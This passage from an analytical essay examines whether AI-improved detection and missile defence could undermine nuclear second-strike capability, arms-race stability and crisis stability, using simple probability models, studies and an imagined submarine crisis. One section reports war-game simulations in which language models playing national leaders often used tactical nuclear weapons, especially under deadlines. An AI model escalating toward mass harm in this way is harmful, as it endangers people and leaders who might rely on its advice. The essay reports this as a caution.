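Winter-Levy said that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, could cost the United States around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Pimpale expects AI to reduce such costs by doing most of the engineering and paperwork, and imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to counter each weapon the other adds. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can add missiles for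 less than the defender spends to stop them. That advantage would shift to the defender if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000.

That would be a hundredfold cut. The essay forecasts a tenfold cut, which would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's. Even that looks difficult on Pimpale's evidence from two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration make up between half and 70% of their spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, their costs would still be a third to a half of what they are now.

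Pimpale replies that components would also become cheaper. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the price pays for research and testing, spread over few units. This is a fair point about products made in small numbers, but a country that bought tens of thousands of identical interceptors would already spread those costs over many units, so AI would save less on each one.

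### Would leaders trust it enough to act?

Lalwani asked what a president would do if advisers said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president might doubt the system, or might believe it and still not risk the country on a strike that nobody could rehearse. Winter-Levy added that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because American leaders thought the public would not tolerate it.

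History offers some further support. Ludvik writes that great powers have considered disarming strikes against small nuclear arsenals but have never carried one out in a crisis, even though those arsenals might not have survived. Conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography all contributed to this restraint. However, the evidence comes from few crises, and two of the conditions behind the restraint may be changing. Ludvik finds that leaders who considered such strikes strongly preferred conventional weapons, which are now accurate enough for some of these targets. Lieber and Press also argue that accurate nuclear weapons can be less powerful, so they would kill fewer civilians. Pimpale suggests they would kill tens of thousands of people, compared with millions for older weapons.

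Leaders would also have to decide how much retaliation they could accept. Winter-Levy said that most academics in the field see little use in destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating, but that supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US government policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. In the example with 100 launchers, those supporters might consider a strike successful even if five survived. Better detection could therefore tempt some leaders to strike well before it made a perfect strike possible.

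A country that could disable every other nuclear arsenal might prefer threatening a strike to carrying one out. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, fear that such a country might dictate terms or annex territory, though they doubt that AI will easily give any country this power. To make its threat credible, the country would have to reveal something about its capability, and a rival could then disperse its weapons.

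Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea have a thousand times North Korea's economic power but can rarely force it to do anything important. This example shows how well nuclear weapons protect a weak country that can still retaliate, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if the country lost that ability.

### Could AI speed up the invention of new sensors?

AI could also help scientists invent better sensors, which would make forecasts based on today's technology less reliable. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one was first deployed, sensing would be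 50 years ahead of what planners would have expected by the time that submarine retired.

The tenfold figure is an assumption rather than a forecast. Pruet and colleagues say that researchers have made very few measurements of AI's effect on science and have no sound way to project it. They contrast Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25 with a warning from the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that scientists may keep wrong theories for longer if AI helps them make good predictions from those theories.

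Pruet and colleagues describe one path in which AI discovers superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors more practical at sea. Nobody has confirmed such a discovery. A thousandfold gain in sensitivity would extend a magnetic detector's range tenfold, from 1.2 kilometres to 12, and reduce the number of sensors needed to cover 3 million square kilometres from about 660,000 to 6,600. A rich country might manage that. But the software would also have to remove a thousand times more of the magnetic background, which is usually the main obstacle.

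For progress to become ten times faster overall, AI would have to speed up almost every part of research. Pimpale cites Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a job that do not get faster limit the whole. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the overall gain is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose half the time spent developing a new sensor goes into design and analysis, and half into building prototypes and testing them at sea. Even if AI made design and analysis instantaneous, the project would finish only twice as fast. For it to finish ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work.

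The country would then have to deploy the sensors before its rival adapted. Suppose deployment takes three years, and the rival notices at the start and needs two years to develop quieter submarines, new patrol routes or decoys. The rival would be ready a year before the network was finished. If the advance were only new software for existing sensors, the country might install it in three months without anyone noticing. The rival would remain exposed until two years after it found out.

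Winter-Levy makes the same distinction. A rival can see a country covering the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, but it may not see that the country has become much better at analysing data it already collects. This is a problem for the capabilities-gap argument, because Pimpale's plan needs many satellites and interceptors. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise some of them as civilian satellites, but the rival might find out.

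The lead in AI would also have to last. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to develop the ability to disarm its rival, but puts the current American lead over China at only seven months. The lead could grow if better AI helped to build even better AI. Otherwise, the rival could soon use similar systems to design countermeasures.

### How beliefs can change policy before the technology works

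Governments have to act on what they think a technology can do. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes three stages that trust in a new technology can go through. In the first, people overestimate its effectiveness and may stop looking for its errors. In the second, they trust it too little, often after accidents or disappointments. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, stuck with familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though better ones were available. In the third, experience makes their expectations more accurate.

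Horowitz thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. A government might take more risks because it wrongly believed that AI had given it an advantage in surveillance. Horowitz presents the stages as a simple model and acknowledges that there is little evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces.

The same reasoning applies to a government that fears its rival's AI:

| | The rival thinks detection works | The rival thinks it does not |
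|---|---|---|
| **Detection works** | The rival hides better or builds more weapons | The rival is exposed without knowing it |
| **Detection does not work** | The rival still builds more weapons | Little changes |

AI makes these mistakes hard to correct. The Foreign Policy Research Institute points out that Cold War satellites could count an enemy's missiles, but a picture of a data centre does not reveal what its software can find. A government can learn more from spies and hackers. If they bring back little, it may assume that the enemy can find its hidden weapons.

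According to the institute, something similar happened in the 1980s, when the United States combined more accurate missiles, several warheads per missile, plans for missile defence and better submarine hunting. This gave it a theoretical first-strike capability, which alarmed Moscow and led to dangerous operating practices there, although no attack took place.

### How fear of detection drives an arms race

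Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressed to enlarge or change its forces. Better detection could end it even if every country kept its second-strike capability.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects that countries would most likely respond to better tracking by deploying more nuclear missiles. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and expects 50 to survive an attack. If better detection raised the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher from 50% to 90%, only ten would survive. The country would then need 500 launchers for 50 to survive. Its rival could not be sure that the extra 400 were only for retaliation, and might build more weapons too.

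Cutting arsenals becomes riskier for the same reason. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, halving a force from 100 to 50 would raise the chance of destroying all of it from 0.6% to 8%. Lieber and Press argue against further reductions on this basis. They consider arms racing "nearly inevitable" because the United States will keep improving its sensors and precision weapons for conventional war, whatever it decides about nuclear strategy.

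Their conclusion that it should also improve its counterforce weapons is less well supported. Winter-Levy noted that many academics consider such efforts pointless and destabilising, because rivals respond and a perfect strike remains unachievable. Lieber and Press accept that counterforce weapons could provoke arms races, but think they could also deter an enemy from starting a war and limit the damage if one began.

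A country that could not afford 500 launchers might adopt launch on warning. Its silos would then no longer have to survive an attack, but its leaders would have only minutes to recognise a false alarm. Goldstein and Salib mention more extreme measures, such as giving more people the authority to launch or building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. They stress that these would greatly increase the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. Winter-Levy added that launchers which drive faster to avoid detection will have more accidents.

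A treaty could limit the race by capping surveillance satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign one, because only its rival would gain. The leader might still prefer a treaty to facing a rival with five times as many missiles.

### Does this explain China's build-up?

China is the most important test of whether such fears already affect policy. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. China's three new silo fields are in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia (Wieninger, 2025, *China's Nuclear Rise*). By late 2025, the US Department of Defense counted about 400 Chinese intercontinental missiles (Ellis, 2025, *The Challenge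 of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*).

Cunningham and Fravel (2015) predicted this response in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warning that American capabilities might put strong pressure on China to enlarge its force or adopt launch on warning. Talmadge (2019) judged that China's improvements up to then were largely aimed at survivability. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, thinks China wants to secure its second-strike capability and avoid American coercion, especially over Taiwan.

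The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that experts are divided over whether China is responding to new military threats or pursuing revisionist aims. The threats it names are American missile defences and conventional precision weapons. It does not name better detection, although better detection would make precision weapons more dangerous.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute draws the most direct link to AI. In 2020 it wrote that a US intelligence forecast of a doubling in China's forces "may reflect" Chinese awareness of how well AI could direct a search. This is a guess, since the institute cited no Chinese document or official statement.

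The kind of weapon China has built does not show whether it was responding to better detection. It built 320 silos that anyone can find in satellite images, although a country that feared detection might be expected to build more mobile launchers and submarines. China may have concluded that hiding was becoming unreliable, and that hundreds of silos, some of them empty, would absorb more of an attack. It may equally have wanted missiles it could fire quickly on warning, or enough warheads to get through American defences, and it would have had reason to want both without any advance in AI.

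## How AI detection could lead to escalation in a crisis

In a crisis, leaders may have only hours to respond to a new detection, whereas arms build-ups take years. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Better detection can weaken it long before a splendid first strike becomes possible.

### A simple model of striking first

Suppose a leader thinks there is a probability *q* that the enemy is about to attack. If the leader waits and the attack comes, the country suffers a loss L2. If no attack comes, it loses nothing. If the leader strikes first, the enemy retaliates with whatever survives, and the country suffers a loss L1 whether or not the enemy had planned to attack. Waiting costs *q* × L2 on average, so striking first looks better when

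q > L1/L2

The table applies this to a country that would lose 100 cities if the enemy struck first.

| Damage that a first strike would prevent | Cities lost after striking first (L1) | Threshold for *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 80 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 60 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 40 | 0.40 |

In the top row, the leader should wait unless an attack is almost certain. In the bottom row, striking first looks better even if the leader thinks the chance of an attack is only 45%.

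Better detection lowers the threshold only if it reduces the damage from retaliation. An enemy with 1,000 warheads could lose 60% of them and still destroy all 100 cities with the other 400, so the threshold would stay at 1. An enemy with 100 warheads, one for each city, could destroy only 40 cities after losing the same share, so the threshold would fall to 0.4.

The model leaves out several reasons to wait. Leaders can negotiate or disperse their weapons instead of choosing between a nuclear strike and doing nothing. They may also refuse on moral grounds to start a nuclear war, or prefer a chance of losing no cities to the near certainty of losing 40.

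The model also leaves out one way a crisis could get worse, which the economist Thomas Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If one side's threshold for striking falls, the other has more reason to expect an attack and may put its forces on alert, which makes the first side more afraid. The model is therefore better for showing which changes add to the danger than for predicting when a leader would strike.

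### The RAND workshops of 2017

In May and June 2017, the RAND Corporation held three workshops for specialists, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, on how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report that participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely weaken nuclear stability, but disagreed about how.

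At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could let a country track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on generative adversarial networks, thought the rival could prevent this by fooling the software. At the third workshop, participants suggested attacking the sensors and communications the software relied on. This might work in a war, but in a crisis an attack on a rival's satellites could look like the start of a nuclear strike.

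Geist and Lohn argue that AI may be destabilising because it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty". Workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time would come soon after AI enabled a new capability, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. The workshops are a useful record of what specialists feared in 2017, but they did not test whether leaders would act as the specialists feared.

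*Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) distinguishes between deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation. In deliberate escalation, a country knowingly crosses a threshold. Accidental escalation results from a malfunction or another unplanned event. In inadvertent escalation, a country acts on purpose but does not realise how threatening its rival will find the action. More reliable software would not necessarily prevent inadvertent escalation, because it can happen even when every sensor works as designed.

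### Pressure to use weapons before losing them

A country that thinks an enemy has found its launchers may want to fire its missiles before they are destroyed. Geist and Lohn are especially worried about conventional weapons based near the launchers, because a threat to use them is more believable than a nuclear threat. They cite unpublished RAND calculations in which covering one mobile launcher takes three powerful submarine-launched warheads arriving after ten minutes. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do the same, and conventional weapons might work from a few minutes' flight away.

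But firing first could be much worse for the weaker country than losing its launchers. Suppose an attack on launchers in remote areas would kill one million people, while retaliation for a nuclear first strike would kill 20 million. L1/L2 would be 20, so the country should not strike first even if it were certain of an attack. Firing first would reduce its losses only if the strike destroyed much of the enemy's force, which a small arsenal usually can't do.

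The pressure is therefore more likely to make a country disperse its weapons or prepare to launch on warning. Those steps have their own risks of accident and loss of control. The argument against firing first is weaker for a leader who expects the enemy to overthrow the government anyway, because they may care less about what happens to the country afterwards.

### Conventional submarine hunting

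A navy trying to protect its ships from attack submarines may also threaten a rival's missile submarines, because it uses the same aircraft, sonar and software to find both. The rival can see the hunt but cannot easily tell which submarines the navy is looking for.

Official statements may add to the suspicion. In 2018 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that China's armed missile submarines would give it a capability that "must be countered". Stefanick points out that Harris could have meant missile defence as well as submarine hunting. Stefanick also cites a 2020 article in which Bradford Dismukes wrote that the US Navy had made it known it was considering attacks on Russian submarines in their bastions. American public strategy no longer emphasises such attacks as it did in the 1980s.

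A navy could also sink a missile submarine by mistake. Suppose three missile submarines are in an area where a navy sinks everything that its software labels an attack submarine. If each missile submarine has an independent 10% chance of being mislabeled as an attack submarine, the navy has a 27% chance of sinking at least one (1 − 0.9³). The country that owns the submarines might not know for days whether it had lost one or the crew was keeping radio silence.

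Better classification would make this mistake less likely. With a 1% error rate, the chance falls to 3%. But the improvement would also help a navy hunt missile submarines, and its rival would have to guess how the navy was using it.

A country might also choose to tolerate the loss of a missile submarine in a conventional war, especially if it had other nuclear forces. The Soviet Union tolerated American attack submarines following its missile submarines for years, but that was in peacetime, when the submarines were not under attack.

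### False and misread detections

A false alarm is more dangerous when leaders already fear an attack. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on a day without an attack. If leaders think there is a 1% chance of an attack that day, an alarm should raise their estimate to 50%. If in a severe crisis they already think the chance is 20%, the same alarm should raise it to 96%.

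A correct detection can also mislead. Software might detect that launchers have left their garrisons and classify this as preparation for war, but a country might also move its launchers because it fears being attacked. Better surveillance would detect more of these movements without necessarily revealing the reason for them.

Zatsepina argues that differences in how countries think about deterrence make such errors more likely. Russia's doctrine of "strategic deterrence" covers military and non-military pressure in peacetime and wartime, including the use of force. Software built on Western assumptions might label a Russian warning as the start of an attack. Secrecy adds to the problem because past nuclear close calls may still be classified and so missing from the training data. Zatsepina's analysis is conceptual and offers no evidence about the software Russia uses.

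There are good reasons to expect leaders to check before acting. During the Cold War, officers recognised false warnings in time. A mistaken report of a rival's submarine is also less urgent than one of incoming missiles, because the country that receives it can investigate without immediately risking its own weapons.

### Overtrust in machine output

Automation bias is a tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It could lead an officer to accept a false detection even when the raw data contradict it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

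*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

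In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot show this because the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets already knew more about AI.

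Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include cases in which participants had already given the right answer and kept it.

A smaller experiment resembled a nuclear crisis more closely. In *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, Tao describes giving 113 people one minute and 45 seconds to consider each of five imaginary confrontations between the United States and North Korea. In the last one, 25 warning indicators suggested little danger, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and recommended striking first.

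| Group | Share that launched a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in all four earlier rounds | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed badly in one earlier round | 9.1% |

Seeing one failure seems to have been enough to make people check the evidence again. Showing people a failure would be an inexpensive way to train them, but judging by the percentages, only about 11 people in the middle group launched. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and Tao did not test whether they would have followed a human adviser just as readily.

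Across all the scenarios in the experiment, people tended to launch once they put the chance of an enemy attack above about 61%. This figure can be roughly compared with the first-strike model, but it comes from a survey and is not an estimate of what a president would do.

Professional training therefore seems likely to reduce automation bias without eliminating it. Officers who have used a submarine detector successfully for years may trust it too much in its first war. They might also reject a correct report. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

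### Less time to decide

Faster detection can put pressure on a country to attack before it loses track of the weapons it has found. Suppose a navy is tracking all five of a rival's missile submarines and loses track of each one at a random time, after ten hours on average. The chance that it is still tracking all five is 61% after one hour and 8% after five hours. A leader who wanted to disarm the rival might feel the opportunity was about to disappear. Geist and Lohn expect the opportunity to attack mobile launchers to last only minutes.

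Even if governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use, a person with two minutes to decide may have little choice but to accept the computer's assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) reports that some strategists doubt that such promises would hold under the time pressure of a crisis.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) suggests that deadlines can strongly affect how AI systems act when they play national leaders. In its simulation, three language models played 21 nuclear crises against one another. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. GPT-5.2 used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Full-scale nuclear war occurred only three times, twice because the simulation randomly replaced a model's choice with a more extreme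 one.

The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. The players were also AI models, whose choices are poor evidence of how human leaders behave. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), which reports another wargame with AI players, argues that nobody yet knows why such models escalate. The results are more useful as a warning against relying on these models for advice than as a forecast of what governments would do. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes even wargames with people as crucial but insufficient, because no simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

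AI could also give leaders more time. If analysts needed five minutes to assess a warning and software needed one, leaders would gain four minutes to think or call the other side. Their procedures would affect whether they used the time that way. A country with submarines that are hard to find already has less need to hurry.

### Bombers and drones with unclear missions

Distant sensors cannot show whether a bomber is carrying nuclear or conventional weapons. If software detected that a rival's bombers had left their bases, the rival might be preparing a nuclear attack or a conventional raid, or moving the bombers to protect them from an expected strike. After Ukraine attacked its bombers in June 2025, for example, Russia had a reason to move them that was unrelated to starting a nuclear war.

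Drones raise a similar problem. A drone near a bastion could be mapping the seabed, looking for attack submarines or following a missile submarine. Geist and Lohn warn that forces able to find and attack mobile launchers would have to operate close to the launchers, so the arrival of these forces could cause alarm even if nobody planned to use them.

However, bombers are slow enough to leave time to ask what they are doing, and countries have long experience of watching one another's patrols. Shooting down a drone may also be less likely to cause a war than shooting down a crewed aircraft. In 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed people in response to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But a country may also send a drone somewhere it would not risk sending a crew.

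### How better warning could calm a crisis

A reliable warning system is useful when it detects nothing. In the earlier example, leaders in a severe crisis thought there was a 20% chance of attack that day. If the system detected no attack, they could lower their estimate to about 0.25%, because the system detects 99% of real attacks. They would then have much less reason to strike first or put more weapons on alert.

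Machine learning could also reduce false alarms, but leaders would then have more reason to believe each alarm. If the probability of a false alarm fell from 1% to 0.1% a day, leaders who had thought an attack was 1% likely would raise their estimate to 91% after an alarm, instead of 50%. They would still need an independent check for the rare occasions when the better system was wrong.

Geist and Lohn see reliable early warning as one of the main ways AI could make nuclear war less likely. But they add that a country might take more risks if it believed it could predict its rival's response. An attacker might also think it had found a way to fool the software and strike without setting off an alarm.

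Zatsepina doubts the argument that AI could be stabilising because it depends on transparent software, shared rules and mutual trust. This is a strong objection to joint systems, but a weaker one to a country's own warning network. Fewer false alarms there would help both sides, even without mutual trust or transparent software, because the country's leader would be more likely to conclude correctly that no attack is coming.

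### A submarine contact in an imaginary crisis

Suppose countries A and B are close to war over an island. B's nuclear force consists of four missile submarines, two at sea and two in port, and each can destroy ten of A's cities. If B struck first, A would lose 40 cities. If A struck first, it could destroy the two submarines in port, but the two at sea would destroy 20 cities. A's threshold for striking first is therefore 20/40, or 0.5.

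A's sonar software then reports contact with one of the submarines at sea, with 90% confidence. When A's navy checked similar reports in the past, only 30% were correct. The table assumes that A can destroy the submarine if the contact is real.

| Situation | Submarines expected to survive A's strike | Cities A expects to lose | A's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contact | 2 | 20 | 0.50 |
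| A uses the past success rate of 30% | 1.7 | 17 | 0.43 |
| A trusts the stated confidence of 90% | 1.1 | 11 | 0.28 |
| B's other two submarines have also submerged, and A still trusts the contact | 3.1 | 31 | 0.78 |

A could send an attack submarine to check the contact quietly, but the nearest one is two days away, so it sends an aircraft to drop sonobuoys. B's radar detects the aircraft. Even if the contact is really a freighter, B now knows that A is searching near B's missile submarines.

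B cannot tell whether the aircraft is looking for those submarines or for attack submarines that threaten A's ships. Firing first would bring full retaliation from A, whose nuclear forces B cannot disarm. B could send fighters to drive the aircraft away, but this might start the war it wants to avoid. B decides to send its other two missile submarines to sea, where they will be safer.

A's satellites show both submarines leaving port. A's leaders raise their estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack from 2% to 20%, which is still below every threshold in the table. They then receive a satellite report of a possible missile launch. If such a report is ten times as likely during a real attack as at other times, it raises their estimate to 71%. If their estimate had still been 2%, the same report would have raised it only to 17%.

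The most dangerous time is while B's two submarines are on the surface. Their departure has already alarmed A's leaders, but A can still destroy them, so striking first looks better at 71% whether or not the leaders trust the sonar contact too much. Once the submarines submerge, the threshold for striking rises to 78% and waiting looks better again. B's precaution of sending them to sea eventually makes a first strike less attractive, but it increases the danger for the first few hours.

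A's leaders decide to wait for a radar to check the satellite report. The radar would detect a real launch 95% of the time and, when there is no launch, would falsely report one 5% of the time. It detects nothing, and their estimate falls from 71% to 12%, below every threshold. If B had told A why its submarines were leaving, and A had believed it, the leaders might never have come so close to striking.

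### Which restraints could work

Stefanick cites David Logan, a specialist on China's nuclear forces, who suggests that the United States might limit anti-submarine operations against Chinese missile submarines, accepting some loss of conventional advantage. Such a limit could reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation without a treaty, but China could verify only part of it. China could watch American patrol aircraft and surface ships but might not notice a quiet attack submarine following one of its missile submarines.

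In an agreement on protected patrol areas, each side would stay out of a defined part of the sea where the other's missile submarines patrol. Violations would be easier to detect because each country could monitor its own area with seabed sensors and aircraft. This arrangement would suit Russia and China better than the United States because they keep missile submarines in bastions, which are defended waters near their coasts. A country could also use its area to shelter attack submarines, and other countries would object if the area covered international waters or sea that they claimed.

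An enemy would also know to look in the agreed area. In Stefanick's earlier search scenario, ten hunters searched 3 million square kilometres. If the missile submarines stayed in a protected area a fifth that size and the agreement collapsed, the same hunters could sweep all of it in about 13 days. The area would therefore have to be large or well defended.

Geist and Lohn suggest a verifiable agreement to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike at a minimum distance from land-based mobile launchers. With a limit of 1,000 kilometres, a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres per hour would take about 67 minutes to arrive, though a ballistic missile would take only minutes. Satellites could check airfields, ships and land-based launchers for violations, but not submerged submarines.

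Requiring people to confirm detections is easier to introduce but harder to verify. A navy could require an officer to examine the original recording before seeing the software's score, and require evidence from a second kind of sensor before treating a contact as real. It could also show officers realistic software failures during training, as Tao's experiment suggests. A rival could watch a demonstration of these procedures but could not confirm that the navy would follow them in a crisis. The navy would still benefit, because it would be less likely to act on its own mistakes.

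Workshop participants at RAND also thought it would be easier to monitor sensor platforms than AI. However, limits on equipment would become less reliable as the software improved.

Geist and Lohn consider a more radical form of openness, in which a country would share the software that advises its leaders on escalation. A rival could then see which actions might provoke a dangerous response. But it could also use that knowledge to act just short of provoking one, or look for ways to fool the software. Few governments would accept this while they still hide much simpler facts about their nuclear forces.

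Crisis channels require much less trust. Two governments can test a telephone line every day to verify that it works and that the right officials answer, and they can agree in advance on messages for a lost submarine, an accidental launch or a dispersal of forces. They cannot verify that a message is true, but it is more useful if the receiver can check part of it. For example, if A promised to withdraw its patrol aircraft within an hour, B could check by radar whether they left.
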